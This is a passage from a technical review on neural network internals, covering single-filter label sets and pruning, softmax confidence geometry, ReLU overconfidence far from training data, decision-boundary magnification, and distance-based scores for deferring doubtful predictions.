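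In a comparison of three networks on CIFAR-10, the networks with less noise were more accurate, as expected if low noise causes high accuracy. VGG-6, a shallower network, had 3.14 noise entries per filter in its last convolutional layer and an accuracy of 0.92. VGG-16 had 1.5 and 0.94, and a variant with different pooling had 1.1 and 0.955. VGG-6 was less accurate than VGG-16 even though its label sets were smaller (2.6 labels against 2.88), which should have made the correct answer stand out more. Tzach and colleagues argue that its extra noise outweighed this advantage.

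Meir, Tzach and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a universal mechanism for successful deep learning*, extended the method to CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and to the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, VGG-16's noise fell from 988 entries per filter in layer 2 to 16 in layer 10, while accuracy rose from 35% to 75%. From layer 10 to layer 13, however, the noise rose to 277 and accuracy barely changed. By their formula, the ratio of signal to this noise is

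(labels in a filter's sets × total number of labels) / noise entries,

which drops from about 32 in layer 10 to about 5 in layer 13. Meir and colleagues consider layers 11 to 13 redundant for such small images. That would explain why accuracy stops rising, but not why a sevenfold drop in the ratio costs less than one percentage point.

EfficientNet-B0, a different image classifier, reached 87% on CIFAR-100 with about twice the noise of VGG-16's layer 10. The signal-to-noise ratio is thus a poor guide to accuracy, and Meir and colleagues accept that it does not reliably rank different architectures. On ImageNet, accuracy rose from 2% to 75% through EfficientNet's stages, and noise mostly fell. The final label sets averaged 4.4 labels, only slightly more than the 3 on CIFAR-100 despite ten times as many classes, so the pattern of small label sets seems fairly general.

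### Pruning by shared labels

The best evidence for the label sets comes from using them to decide which connections to delete. Meir and colleagues deleted every weight from layer 10 to the new output layer that fell outside a filter's label sets. This removed about 95% of the 204,800 weights, and a few rounds of retraining restored the original accuracy of about 75%.

In *Advanced deep architecture pruning using single filter performance*, Tzach, Meir and colleagues (2025) pruned connections between convolutional layers, keeping a connection only if the two filters it joined shared at least one label. In VGG-11, a shorter version of VGG-16, this removed between 50% and 90% of the connections, depending on the layer. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 76.0% to 75.8% and recovered after brief retraining.

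Deleting the same proportion at random reduced accuracy to 1%, the chance level. Retraining raised it only to 61% after deleting whole connections between filters, and to 68% after deleting individual weights. The label sets therefore help identify connections that matter to the network, even though the sets come from a substitute output layer.

The sets of labels can also be chosen arbitrarily. In another experiment, Tzach and colleagues assigned each filter an arbitrary set of 7 to 12 labels before training, connected the filters accordingly, and trained the network from scratch. It reached 75.7% accuracy. When they attached new output layers to this network, accuracy was 45% at layer 5, between 19% and 31% at layers 6 to 9, and 76% at layer 10. Good final accuracy apparently doesn't require the steady improvement from layer to layer that is central to the proposed mechanism.

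### Attention heads and single units in transformers

Transformers have groups of units built into their design. Each attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, each with its own units. *Unified CNNs and transformers underlying learning mechanism reveals multi-head attention modus vivendi* (Koresh, Gross and colleagues, 2025) applied the single-unit method to a small image transformer with four heads per layer and 64 units per head.

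A CIFAR-100 label counted as a head's own if it appeared in that head's label sets at least twice as often as in any other head's. In the last layer, 74 of the 100 labels met this condition, compared with 39 in the layer before. Each head also classified its own labels more accurately than the other heads did. One head had all five labels from each of two broad categories, while random selections of 25 labels contained an average of 0.015 complete categories.

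Noise again did not predict accuracy. Between the outputs of the last two blocks, noise rose from about 300 to 417 entries per unit, while accuracy improved from 79.7% to 81.1%. Koresh and colleagues attribute the improvement to larger label sets, which more than offset the noise in their ratio.

That explanation does not cover a later experiment by Gross, Halevi and colleagues in *Low-latency vision transformers via large-scale multi-head attention* (2025). They treated each head as a single unit and trained versions of the same transformer with 4, 8, 16 or 32 heads in the last block. Going from 4 heads to 32 reduced the signal-to-noise ratio from 277 to 11, but accuracy stayed at about 81%. They also concluded that networks with many heads do not rely on each head specializing in a separate set of labels.

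In *Learning Mechanism Underlying NLP Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning*, Tzach, Gross and colleagues (2025) grouped words by the mistakes of BERT-6, a small language model that fills in missing words. They linked two words if the model often confused each with the other. The twelve months formed one group, which also included "can" because "may" is both a month and a verb similar in meaning to "can". However, these are groups of outputs, which one can find without looking at any hidden unit.

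In *Single-Nodal Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in NLP Models*, Rosner, Gross and colleagues (2026) returned to the hidden units of BERT-6. They trained a new output network on the 768 attention units of the last block, then silenced all but one unit. With a single unit, the model correctly filled in about 3.7 different tokens at least once, and it got those tokens right 40% of the time. But it gave one of the same few answers for almost every missing word, so only about 3% of its answers were correct.

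With 64 units, the number of tokens rose to about 3,500. Taking the 64 units from one head or from all over the layer made almost no difference, so by this measure a head in BERT-6 is not a special group. Using all twelve heads instead of one raised accuracy per token from 4% to 37%.

Rosner and colleagues also calculated the maximum number of labels a single unit could support in a task with 64 labels. The output layer's score for label j is w_j·x + b_j, where x is the unit's activation. Each score is a straight line in x, so a unit can support only the labels whose lines are highest at some value of x. Single units recognized about 4.5 labels on average, close to this limit. The limit was similar for a network with random weights, so training hardly changed how many labels a unit could support. It mainly moved the activations for each class into the range where the correct label scores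 highest.

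## Why are outputs uncertain near a decision boundary, and can they be certain far from all data?

The weights of the output layer determine how confident a network is, as well as which answer it gives. For a yes-or-no question, the logit is z = w·h + b, where h is the last hidden activation, and the decision boundary is the flat surface where z = 0. The vector w is at right angles to this surface. If an activation starts on the boundary and moves a distance d along w, the logit rises from 0 to ‖w‖d, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. Moving parallel to the boundary changes nothing. So

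probability of "yes" = sigmoid(‖w‖d),

where d is negative on the "no" side. In the XOR network, ‖w‖ is 22.4, which is why hidden points only 0.224 from the boundary get a confidence of 0.993.

The formula includes the distance to the boundary but not the distance to the training data. Confidence is therefore low near the boundary and high far from it, even where no training input produced a nearby activation.

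The length of w determines how quickly confidence rises with distance from the boundary. The XOR network is less than 95% confident only within 0.13 of its boundary. Halving w and b leaves the boundary in place but doubles the width of this band, so that all the training points fall inside it, with a confidence of 92%. *Some Insights into the Geometry and Training of Neural Networks* (van den Berg, 2016) describes the same effect for single sigmoid-like units. Training that only scales up the output weights and bias by the same factor therefore makes a network more confident without changing any of its answers.

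With more than two answers, the same relation holds for each pair. The softmax function gives log(p_i/p_j) = z_i − z_j, which equals ‖w_i − w_j‖d_ij, where d_ij is the signed distance to the surface on which answers i and j tie. The probability of answer i is therefore

p_i = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−‖w_i − w_j‖d_ij)),

where the sum runs over all the other answers j. Small doubts about many rivals add up. If the top answer leads every rival by 5 logits, its probability is 0.993 with one rival, 0.943 with nine and only 0.13 with 999.

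Trained image classifiers usually place inputs far from any boundary by this measure. *ADS-C* (2026) reports a median top probability above 0.99999 on CIFAR-10. But across three datasets, the top answer led the runner-up by less than one logit on 2.4% to 13.4% of inputs, making it less than about 2.7 times as likely.

### New inputs to the XOR network

Inputs other than the original four show how the confidence varies:

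| Input (x1, x2) | Hidden point | Distance to nearest cluster | Logit | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (3, 0) | (3, 2) | 1.41 | −15 | 0.9999997 |
| (100, −99.5) | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (−100, −100) | (0, 0) | 0 | −5 | 0.993 |

The input (0.5, 0) lands midway between the hidden points (0, 0) and (1, 0), which have opposite answers, so an output of exactly 0.5 is reasonable. The input (3, 0) lands far from every cluster, and the training data doesn't indicate what its answer should be, yet the network's output for it is more certain than for any input the network was built to handle.

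The last two inputs are both very far from the data. One happens to fall on the boundary, so the network's output for it is maximally uncertain. The other turns both hidden units off, which gives it exactly the same hidden activations as the ordinary input (0, 0), so nothing computed from the hidden layer can distinguish the two.

### Why ReLU networks become certain far away

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the behaviour at (3, 0) is typical. Take almost any input x and multiply it by a growing number α, so that it moves along a ray away from the origin. The confidence of a ReLU classifier then approaches 1. The proof has four steps:

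1. Each ReLU unit is either on or off. The inputs that share one pattern of on and off units form a polytope, a region with flat sides, and within it every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The network has finitely many polytopes.
2. Polytopes are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can never re-enter it. The ray therefore crosses only finitely many and stays in the last one forever.
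3. In that last polytope, the logit for answer k is α(v_k·x) + a_k, where v_k and a_k are fixed. The answer with the largest v_k·x pulls ahead of all the others by an amount that grows in proportion to α.
4. The softmax function turns a lead that grows without limit into a probability that approaches 1.

The theorem requires that no two answers have the same v_k in the last polytope. Hein and colleagues thought that a normally trained network would hardly ever break this condition unless its output was constant. The hand-built XOR network breaks it on half the plane. Wherever x1 + x2 is negative, both hidden units are off and the output is constant, so the confidence stays at 0.993 however far the input moves. The theorem applies on the other half. For example, the input (α, 0) has the logit 10(1.5 − α) once α is at least 1, which falls without limit as α grows.

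Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, divides all the logits by a constant. The network still becomes overconfident, only farther from the data. Dividing by 10 lowers the XOR network's confidence at (3, 0) to 0.82, but at (30, 0) the scaled logit is −28.5 and the network is practically certain again.

*Exactness at Inference* (2026) cautions that people often overstate the scope of the theorem, which is about ReLU networks. If the last hidden layer used tanh, its activations would stay between −1 and 1, so the logits would be bounded, although they could still be large. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to images, because pixels have a maximum brightness and a ray soon leaves the permitted range.

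Even so, Hein and colleagues found overconfidence without going far. They multiplied images of random noise by increasing factors until their classifiers were 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for house numbers. When they moved the pixel values back into the permitted range, the classifiers were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images.

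Some inputs, such as time, have no natural maximum. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) extends the theorem to models that take time as an input. On synthetic and real data, the predictions reached their limiting distribution within a few years after the observations given to the model.

### Attempts to remove the overconfidence

Some classifiers become uncertain far from all data. In a radial basis function network, each unit responds to how close the input is to a stored training example. Far from all the examples, every response fades to zero, so the logits become equal and every answer is equally likely. Hein and colleagues also proved this, and concluded that overconfidence far from the data comes from the ReLU architecture.

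They also tried to reduce the problem by adding noise images to the training data and penalizing the network for favoring any class on them, or on the small variations of them that they could find with the highest confidence. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, this lowered the mean confidence on noise from 0.83 to 0.10, the minimum for ten classes. Confidence on house numbers fell from 0.80 to 0.26, and the test error did not rise. But confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs, which look much more like the training images, stayed at 0.76. The theorem still holds for the retrained network, and multiplying noise images by a median factor of 45 made it 99.9% confident.

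Another approach keeps the trained network but treats its output weights as uncertain. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, put a Gaussian distribution over these weights and averaged the predictions. For two classes, this approximately replaces the logit z by

z / √(1 + πv/8),

where v is the variance of the logit at that input. Far along a ray, z and √v both grow in proportion to the distance, so their ratio levels off and the confidence stays below 1. A logit of 0 remains 0, so the boundary doesn't move and no answer changes.

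Confidence that levels off below 1 can still be much too high. Suppose that the output weights and bias of the XOR network vary independently, each with an arbitrary standard deviation of 2. The confidence at (1, 1), an XOR input, drops to 0.82, yet along the ray through (1, 0) it levels off at 0.996. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, addressed this by adding a random function whose variance is negligible near the data and grows with the cube of the distance. At 100 times the distance, the logit is 100 times larger, but its standard deviation is about 1,000 times larger. The ratio of the logit to its standard deviation therefore shrinks towards zero, and all the answers become equally likely, for any number of classes. They note that an earlier method by Meinke and Hein achieves the same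 limit without treating the weights as uncertain.

*On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) proves that the usual uncertainty scores computed from several ordinary ReLU networks also settle to fixed values far from the data. Training several networks and comparing their answers is therefore not enough to ensure uncertainty there.

### Do unfamiliar images land far from the boundary?

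Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, argued that pictures of two-dimensional networks give a misleading impression of deep ones. In two dimensions, the obvious way to make an unfamiliar input is to scale up a familiar one, as the theorem describes. An unfamiliar input to an image classifier is more likely to be a picture of something else.

Their explanation starts from the geometry of the last hidden layer. If the biases are small, the region for each answer is roughly a cone that starts at the origin and surrounds that answer's weight vector. The boundaries all meet near the origin, so a short activation is close to all of them. The later layers respond to properties that distinguish the training classes. An unrelated image has few of these properties, or has them in unusual combinations, so its activation tends to be short or to point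 between the weight vectors, and either one lowers confidence.

Pearce and colleagues trained a small network on digits reduced to 9 × 9 black or white pixels, then gave it 2^27 random patterns, about 134 million. The patterns that got the highest confidence were noisy but had recognizable features of the digits.

They also measured how well confidence separates familiar from unfamiliar images, using each of five datasets in turn as the training data and the other four as unfamiliar data. The network's output was more uncertain for a random unfamiliar image than for a random familiar one 88.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They attributed 4.2 points of the shortfall to unfamiliar images that landed in regions of high confidence, including cases where overlapping classes had made some training images uncertain. They attributed the other 7.4 points to unfamiliar images that landed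 among the training activations, as (−100, −100) does in the XOR network. This split depends on how well their statistical model described the training activations, but it suggests that the overlap between unfamiliar and training activations is the larger problem. That overlap almost disappeared in networks pretrained on ImageNet.

These results are compatible with Hein and colleagues' findings. Unrelated images are often near a boundary, but it is still easy to find regions of near-certainty by deliberately adjusting the images. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network had a mean confidence of 0.83 on noise images, and adjusting each pixel by at most 0.3 of the brightness range raised it to 1.000. The adjusted images did not visibly resemble any training class.

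### Training stretches space near boundaries

Training also determines how quickly a hidden activation crosses the decision boundary as the input changes. *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries* (Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues, 2023) measures this with the volume element from differential geometry. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the hidden activations with respect to the inputs. The metric g = JᵀJ gives the length in activation space of any small step in input space. The volume element, √(det g), is the factor by which the network expands a small patch of inputs. If the network doubles lengths in one direction and triples them at right angles, the factor is 6.

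The first networks had one hidden layer and learned to separate points on either side of a wavy line. Before training, the magnification had no clear relation to the line. In an infinitely wide random network, it depends only on the distance from the origin. After training, it was largest near the peaks of the wave. The magnification followed the boundary closely in networks with 250 hidden units, but the pattern was blurred in those with 5.

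Zavatone-Veth and colleagues blended one image into another pixel by pixel and measured the magnification along the way. The magnification peaked near the point where the network's answer changed, both between digits in a shallow network and between a horse and a frog in a 34-layer ResNet. In the ResNet, the contrast in magnification between the boundary and the original images was weakest in the first block of layers and strongest in the last.

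The middle of a blend is the part least like any training image, so the peak might have come from unfamiliarity instead of the boundary. Two further results make this less likely. Blends of three correctly classified images of the same class showed no such expansion, and space did expand near boundaries that the network had put in the wrong place. A network trained without labels, using a method called Barlow Twins, also expanded space near the boundaries of a linear classifier fitted to its activations afterwards. A network trained with SimCLR, another label-free method, showed no clear pattern.

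*Category learning in deep neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal, 2025) explains why expansion near boundaries should help. It shows that minimizing the average cross-entropy requires activations that carry as much information as possible about the class. A little random noise in the activations does no harm deep inside a class, but near a boundary it can change the answer. An efficient network should therefore spread inputs out where the class probabilities change quickly, and it can pack them together elsewhere.

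Their theory makes this precise with two quantities. The categorical Fisher information measures how sharply the class probabilities change with a small change in the input, and the neural Fisher information measures how sharply the activations change relative to their noise. In a wide network that has learned optimally, the neural quantity follows the categorical one. For two classes and a single input variable x, the categorical quantity is

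p′(x)² / (p(1 − p)),

where p is the true probability of one class and p′ its slope. If p is a sigmoid function of x, this is 25 times larger where p is 0.5 than where it is 0.99.

In networks trained on artificial data and on MNIST, the two quantities came to match. The peak moves slightly to one side of the boundary when one class is more spread out than the other. The theory assumes that the classes overlap and that the network has adapted to the full distribution of the data, so it describes an ideal that training on a limited sample can only approach.

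The same change that stretches the gap between classes also packs each class into a tight cluster. Suppose one class occupies the inputs from −1.5 to −0.5 and the other those from 0.5 to 1.5, so that each class and the gap between them have a width of 1. A hidden unit that computes tanh(5x) widens the gap to 1.97 and shrinks each class to a width of 0.013, which makes the gap almost 150 times as wide as a class. The unit expands the region with little data and contracts the regions where most of the data lie, which is also why so few ordinary images have activations near a boundary.

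It is still unclear whether magnification improves accuracy on new inputs. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues point out that it could also make a network too sensitive, because a small change to an input near the boundary causes a large change in the network's activation.

### Flat in the hidden layer, intricate in pixel space

In pixel space, the boundary between two answers is the set of images that the network maps onto the flat boundary in the last hidden layer, so its shape depends on how each layer folds and stretches the inputs. Even in the XOR network, the single boundary line in the hidden plane corresponds to two parallel lines in the input plane, x1 + x2 = 0.5 and x1 + x2 = 1.5, because the second hidden unit folds the inputs back across the boundary. A deep network has many more units and can fold its inputs again at every layer.

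Distances change too. For a small step, the distance from an image to the boundary in pixel space is roughly

(lead of the top logit) / (rate at which the lead changes per unit of pixel distance).

If the lead is 10 and the rate is 100, the boundary is only about 0.1 away, although the network gives the leading answer more than 99.99% of the probability shared by the two answers. A network can therefore be highly confident about an image that is close to the boundary in pixel space.

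In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) mapped the boundary around 100 CIFAR-10 test images. For each image, they searched for the shortest change that altered the answer, then for the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on for 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next, and random mixtures of these directions usually reached the boundary at similar distances. In an ordinarily trained network, even the later changes were barely visible. The boundary is therefore close to an image throughout a large subspace, not just in a few isolated directions.

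At every point Paiton and colleagues examined, the boundary curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to fool it, moved the boundary farther from the images and flattened it. The training method affected distance and curvature much more than the architecture or the accuracy did.

A class can form a single connected region even when its boundary is intricate. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) found evidence that any two images a network classifies the same way are joined by a path along which the classification never changes. A more intricate boundary does not necessarily make a network more accurate. *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) estimated the size of the boundary in input space and found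 that convolutional networks with smaller boundaries were more accurate, though the relation was less consistent for fully connected networks.

Yousefzadeh (2022), in *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space*, compared the two spaces using a CIFAR-10 network with 64 units in its last hidden layer. The decision boundaries in that layer are flat, so he could compute the exact distance to the nearest one. As a reference, he used the distance to the convex hull of the training data, the set of all weighted averages of the training points. Every test image lies outside the hull in both spaces.

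In the hidden layer, the first test image, a cat, was 2.546 from the nearest decision boundary and 0.508 from the hull. The network must therefore classify any activation within 2.546 of it as "cat", including those of 437 training images and 69 other test images. In this layer, 78.3% of test images were closer to the hull than to a boundary. In pixel space, most were closer to a boundary.

Yousefzadeh then replaced each test image with the nearest point of the hull. This reduced accuracy from above 90% to 33% in pixel space, but didn't change it in the hidden layer. Each hull point averages the pixels or activations of several training images, whose labels help to explain the difference. In the hidden layer, 78% of those images had the same label as the test image, compared with 27% in pixel space.

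The remaining 21.7% of test images were closer to a boundary than to the hull. One showed a bird between parallel wires, unlike any bird in the training set. Its activation was 0.37 from the nearest boundary and 2.14 from the hull. When Yousefzadeh edited out the wires, the distance to the boundary rose to 1.23 and that to the hull fell to 0.61. Low confidence would have given some warning that the original image was unfamiliar, because it was also near a boundary, but not if the image had been equally far from the hull and well inside the region for one answer.

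## Can distance from a cluster tell which outputs to distrust?

A network's answer is doubtful if the activation lies between clusters, where a small shift would change the answer, or outside all of them, where no training input indicates what the answer should be. Confidence is low in the first case, but it is high in the second when the activation is deep inside the region for one answer.

A score that detected both would be useful for deferral, where a system answers when the score is good enough and otherwise passes the input to a person or a slower model.

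### Four scores for two kinds of doubt

- **Top softmax probability** is the network's own confidence.
- **Centroid distance** is the Euclidean distance from the activation h to the centroid m of the predicted class.
- **Mahalanobis distance** also starts from the centroid but measures each direction relative to how much the classes vary along it. Its square is (h − m)ᵀS⁻¹(h − m), where S is the within-class covariance matrix. The standard detector, as Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, describe it, computes this for every class and keeps the smallest value.
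- **Nearest-neighbour distance** is the distance to the k-th closest training activation.

The two-unit layer with Gaussian classes centred on (−1, 0) and (1, 0) shows how the first three differ. Within each class, the two units rise and fall together, and the output layer uses the linear discriminant.

| Activation | Confidence | Distance to nearest centroid | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
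| (1, 0) | 0.996 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | 1.67 |
| (2, 1) | 0.999 | 1.41 | 1.05 |
| (2, −1) | 0.9999998 | 1.41 | 3.16 |

Low confidence flags (0, 0), which is midway between the classes, but confidence is highest at (2, −1), the most unusual point in the table. Only about 0.7% of a class's members have a Mahalanobis distance at least as large as the one at (2, −1). About 25% are at least as far out as (0, 0), so Mahalanobis distance gives little warning there. Plain centroid distance cannot distinguish (2, 1), which lies along the direction in which the class naturally varies, from (2, −1), which lies across it.

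*ReMaD* (2026) points out that Mahalanobis scoring assumes one cluster per class. In Rauber and colleagues' network for house numbers, each digit formed two clusters, one for dark digits and one for light digits. The centroid of such a class can fall in the empty gap between its clusters, and an input whose activation lands on the centroid has a Mahalanobis distance of zero. Its nearest-neighbour distance would be large, but finding that distance requires comparing every new input with stored training activations, which takes a lot of computation for large datasets.

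### Distances between softmax outputs

In *Explorations of the Softmax Space*, Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and Weyde (2025) measured distances between output probabilities instead of hidden activations. They averaged the outputs of the correct training predictions for each class and used these averages as centroids. When k-means started from these centroids, it put all but two of about 59,000 correctly classified MNIST digits in the cluster for the right class.

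The method accepts a prediction only if the network's output is close enough to the centroid of the predicted class, and otherwise returns "unknown". The strictest proposed threshold is the smallest distance at which any wrong prediction for that class occurred. A single very confident mistake can make that threshold tiny, so fixed thresholds from 0.8 down to 0.05 were also tested.

The tests used a convolutional network with about 207,000 parameters on MNIST and a vision transformer with 86 million on CIFAR-10. At a threshold of 0.8, the MNIST network kept nearly every image and got 64 right for each one it got wrong. At 0.05, it deferred 8.2% of the images, and the ratio rose to 632. For the transformer, the ratio rose from 197 to 536 while it deferred only 1.2%. These were the same training images used to compute the centroids, so the results don't show how well the rule works on new images.

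A distance threshold gave mixed results on unfamiliar inputs. When Sikar and colleagues converted CIFAR-10 photographs to the MNIST format, only 3% of them fell within 0.05 of a digit's centroid. But 38.7% of handwritten letters also fell within that distance, even though any digit label for a letter is wrong. The same threshold rejected 32.2% of handwritten digits from another collection.

Sikar and colleagues did not compare their rule with a plain confidence threshold, but the two would probably differ very little. If a centroid gives its class a probability of exactly 1 and an output gives that class 1 − q, the distance between them is 1.41q when the remaining probability all goes to one other class and 1.05q when it is spread evenly over nine. A distance threshold of 0.05 is therefore equivalent to a confidence threshold between 0.953 and 0.965. The real centroids are slightly less extreme,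 with an average distance between them of 1.389 out of a possible 1.414.

So this distance mostly measures uncertainty between classes. It cannot detect an activation like (2, −1), because that activation is far from the boundary and softmax turns that distance into near-certainty.

### Comparing the boundary with the convex hull

Yousefzadeh combined the two kinds of doubt in the last hidden layer. His ambiguity indicator is

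(distance to the nearest decision boundary) − (distance to the convex hull of the training data),

and low values mean that an image is ambiguous. The bird between parallel wires scores −1.77, which rises to 0.62 without the wires. The cat from the same test set scores 2.04. Most of the images that the indicator marked as ambiguous had also been hard for people in earlier psychological experiments.

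The indicator also detected adversarial images, which are altered slightly to change the network's answer. One was 0.0001 from a boundary, compared with 2.494 for the original. Its distance to the hull had fallen from 0.845 to 0.640, so hull distance alone would have made it look more familiar. Every altered test image was closer to a boundary than to the hull. But standard attacks tend to stop soon after crossing a boundary, and Yousefzadeh leaves open whether altered images could stay well away from one.

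Subtracting the two distances can hide how far an activation is from its own cluster. If an activation moves 10 units directly away from its nearest boundary, its distance to the boundary grows by 10 and its distance to the cluster grows by at most 10, so the difference cannot fall. An activation far from its cluster, on the side away from the boundary, can therefore look as unambiguous as one inside the cluster. Using the two distances as separate warnings would avoid this.

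*An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning* (2023) uses a separate hull for each class. This helps because a single hull around all the training data also includes the space between classes, where an activation can be at distance zero without resembling any class.

### Following an input from cluster to cluster

All of these scores use one layer. Tao (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Ensembles*, used every layer, on the idea that an answer is more trustworthy if many other inputs reached it by the same route. The procedure has six steps:

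1. Split the training data into a training set and a validation set in several different ways, and train a network on each training set.
2. Run k-means separately on the input, every hidden layer and the output. To choose k for a layer, plot the total squared distance to the centroids against k and look for the "elbow" where it stops falling steeply.
3. Record each input's path, the sequence of clusters it belongs to from input to output.
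4. Call an input "good" if it passes three tests. It must be close enough to its centroid in every layer, and each step of its path, from one cluster to the next, must be common enough and have high enough accuracy. Choose the three limits by searching for values that give high validation accuracy while excluding few images.
5. Train a second network on each training set, with every "bad" training image included twice, and analyse it in the same way.
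6. For a new input, use the first networks if at least half of them rate it good and those that do agree on a label. Otherwise, apply the same test to the second networks. If that also fails, add up the second networks' outputs and take the highest.

A network can distinguish inputs on the same path, because it keeps the differences within each cluster, which k-means discards. Bullinaria's network, for example, pronounced "pint" correctly even though clustering put it with "tint". Tao's argument that a network cannot distinguish such inputs is therefore too strong. The paths are better understood as a rough way to find inputs that the network handles alike.

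Tao grouped MNIST training images by the step they took between the first two hidden layers of a small network, then averaged each group. The averages showed different digits and sometimes different ways of writing the same digit.

The main test was on CIFAR-10. The first networks were InceptionResNets pretrained on ImageNet, and the second were VGG networks. With ten splits and so 20 networks, the test images divided into three groups:

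| Group | Test images | Accuracy of the 20 networks | Accuracy of a Wide-ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good for the first networks | 5,853 | 99.06% | 99.62% |
| Good for the second networks | 2,106 | 99.29% | 99.57% |
| Good for neither | 2,041 | 77.80% | 89.31% |
| All | 10,000 | 94.77% | 97.51% |

The best single network had an accuracy of 93.56%. With only five splits, accuracy on the last group was 76.7% or 79.7%, depending on how Tao divided the data. The last group has a fifth of the images but about 87% of the errors, so deferring it would reduce the error rate from 5.2% to 0.9%.

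This is a useful way to sort images, but the paths may be only part of the reason it works. An image counts as trusted only if several networks also agree on its label, and agreement is itself a good sign that the label is right. Tao did not report how well agreement alone, or a confidence threshold, would have sorted the same images.

Tao found the method unworkable for larger networks. Many of them are not simple chains of layers, and their layers have so many units that, in Tao's view, clustering stops being meaningful. Tao therefore kept the three groups from the small networks. A normally trained Wide-ResNet classified the first two groups. A second Wide-ResNet, trained with extra copies of the images that were hard for the small networks, classified the third.

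The right-hand column of the table shows that images that are hard for small networks tend to be hard for a large one too. Nobody looked at the Wide-ResNet's own clusters, so the column is not evidence about them. The overall accuracy was 0.18 percentage points higher than an earlier paper had reported for the same type of network, a difference of 18 test images that could easily come from a different training run.

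### Does the guarantee hold?

Tao also offers a guarantee of accuracy on new inputs. Suppose k networks each learn from a separate small portion of the data, and all find roughly the same good region. A pattern that appears in many separate samples is unlikely to be an accident of any one of them, so the error on validation images in that region should be close to the error on new images there.

The networks in the experiments learned from overlapping sets of images. Each split set aside 10,000 of the 50,000 training images for validation and used the other 40,000 for training, so any two training sets shared at least 30,000 images. Tao acknowledges that the analysis fails when the training sets overlap heavily.

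Even with separate training sets, the guarantee would have been weak at this scale. Its lower bound on the probability that a new network would find the region is 1 − 6/(4√k) for k networks, which is only 0.53 for ten. For the bound to reach 0.95, it would take 900 networks, each trained on about 55 of CIFAR-10's training images. The formula also uses half the correct standard deviation. The corrected bound is 1 − 3/√k, which would require 3,600 networks with about 14 images each to reach 0.95.

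The validation error is also probably too low, because Tao chose the limits for good inputs using the same validation images. The 99% accuracy on the test images doesn't depend on the theorem, so it still holds as an experimental result on one dataset.

### Confidence is better at catching mistakes

In recent comparisons, the answer depends on whether the aim is to catch mistakes on familiar kinds of input or to detect unfamiliar ones. *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) found that, in medical imaging, scores based on hidden activations were better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, while scores based on confidence were better at catching errors.

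*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) tested the second task with a ResNet-18 that classified 92.9% of CIFAR-10's test images correctly. Confidence was lower for a random misclassified image than for a random correct one 92.3% of the time. The distance to the predicted class's centroid, with each unit scaled by its standard deviation, was larger for the misclassified image 82.2% of the time. Combining confidence, distance and the entropy of the output probabilities gave 88.1%, which is worse than confidence alone. The logistic regression that combined them was trained to predict the probability of an error rather than to rank the images.

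Gogulapati then chose deferral thresholds with a statistical guarantee that at most 5% of the accepted answers would be wrong. With 1,000 labelled images to set the threshold, entropy accepted 84.8% of test images, and 2.05% of those answers were wrong. The three-part score accepted 80.6%, with 2.21% wrong. With only 250 labelled images, neither distance nor the three-part score could meet the guarantee.

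The guarantee is hard to meet because it covers all 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size that Gogulapati considered. Even a rule that makes no mistakes must accept at least 171 labelled images to qualify, so a score that rates a few wrong answers among the safest soon fails. These results come from one training run and a simple distance measure, but they match a broader pattern. According to *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), careful evaluations have found that elaborate scores rarely catch errors better than softmax-based ones.

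In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) explain that distance to a class cluster mostly repeats what confidence already measures, because training concentrates the differences between classes in the directions that the output layer uses. In their experiments, comparing an activation only with its predicted class, instead of with all the training data, improved a distance score by 5.6 percentage points when the score was used alone, but by only about 0.2 points when it was combined with confidence.

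Distance can add something in the directions that confidence ignores. A small change in a 768-dimensional activation affects confidence only through its component along one direction. Shin and Kim therefore removed the first 512 principal components, which contain most of the differences between classes, and measured the distance to the 100th nearest training activation of the predicted class in what was left. They converted this distance and the confidence into percentiles, s_r and s_m, among correctly classified validation images, and combined them as

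w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r,

choosing the weight w on validation images.

Combining distance with confidence in this way did at least as well as confidence alone in 382 of 385 tests on altered or unusual images, across five networks. The improvements were often small. Two versions of the same transformer improved by 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points, and the larger gain was for the version whose confidence was the poorer guide to errors. Distance from a cluster is therefore worth adding when confidence works badly, provided one first removes what the two measures have in common.

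### Distance is often better at detecting unfamiliar inputs

Kim and Yoon compared scores on images from outside the training distribution. The percentages show how often a score rated a random familiar image as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one:

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 89.9 | 78.7 | 80.8 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 91.8 | 78.4 | 83.4 |
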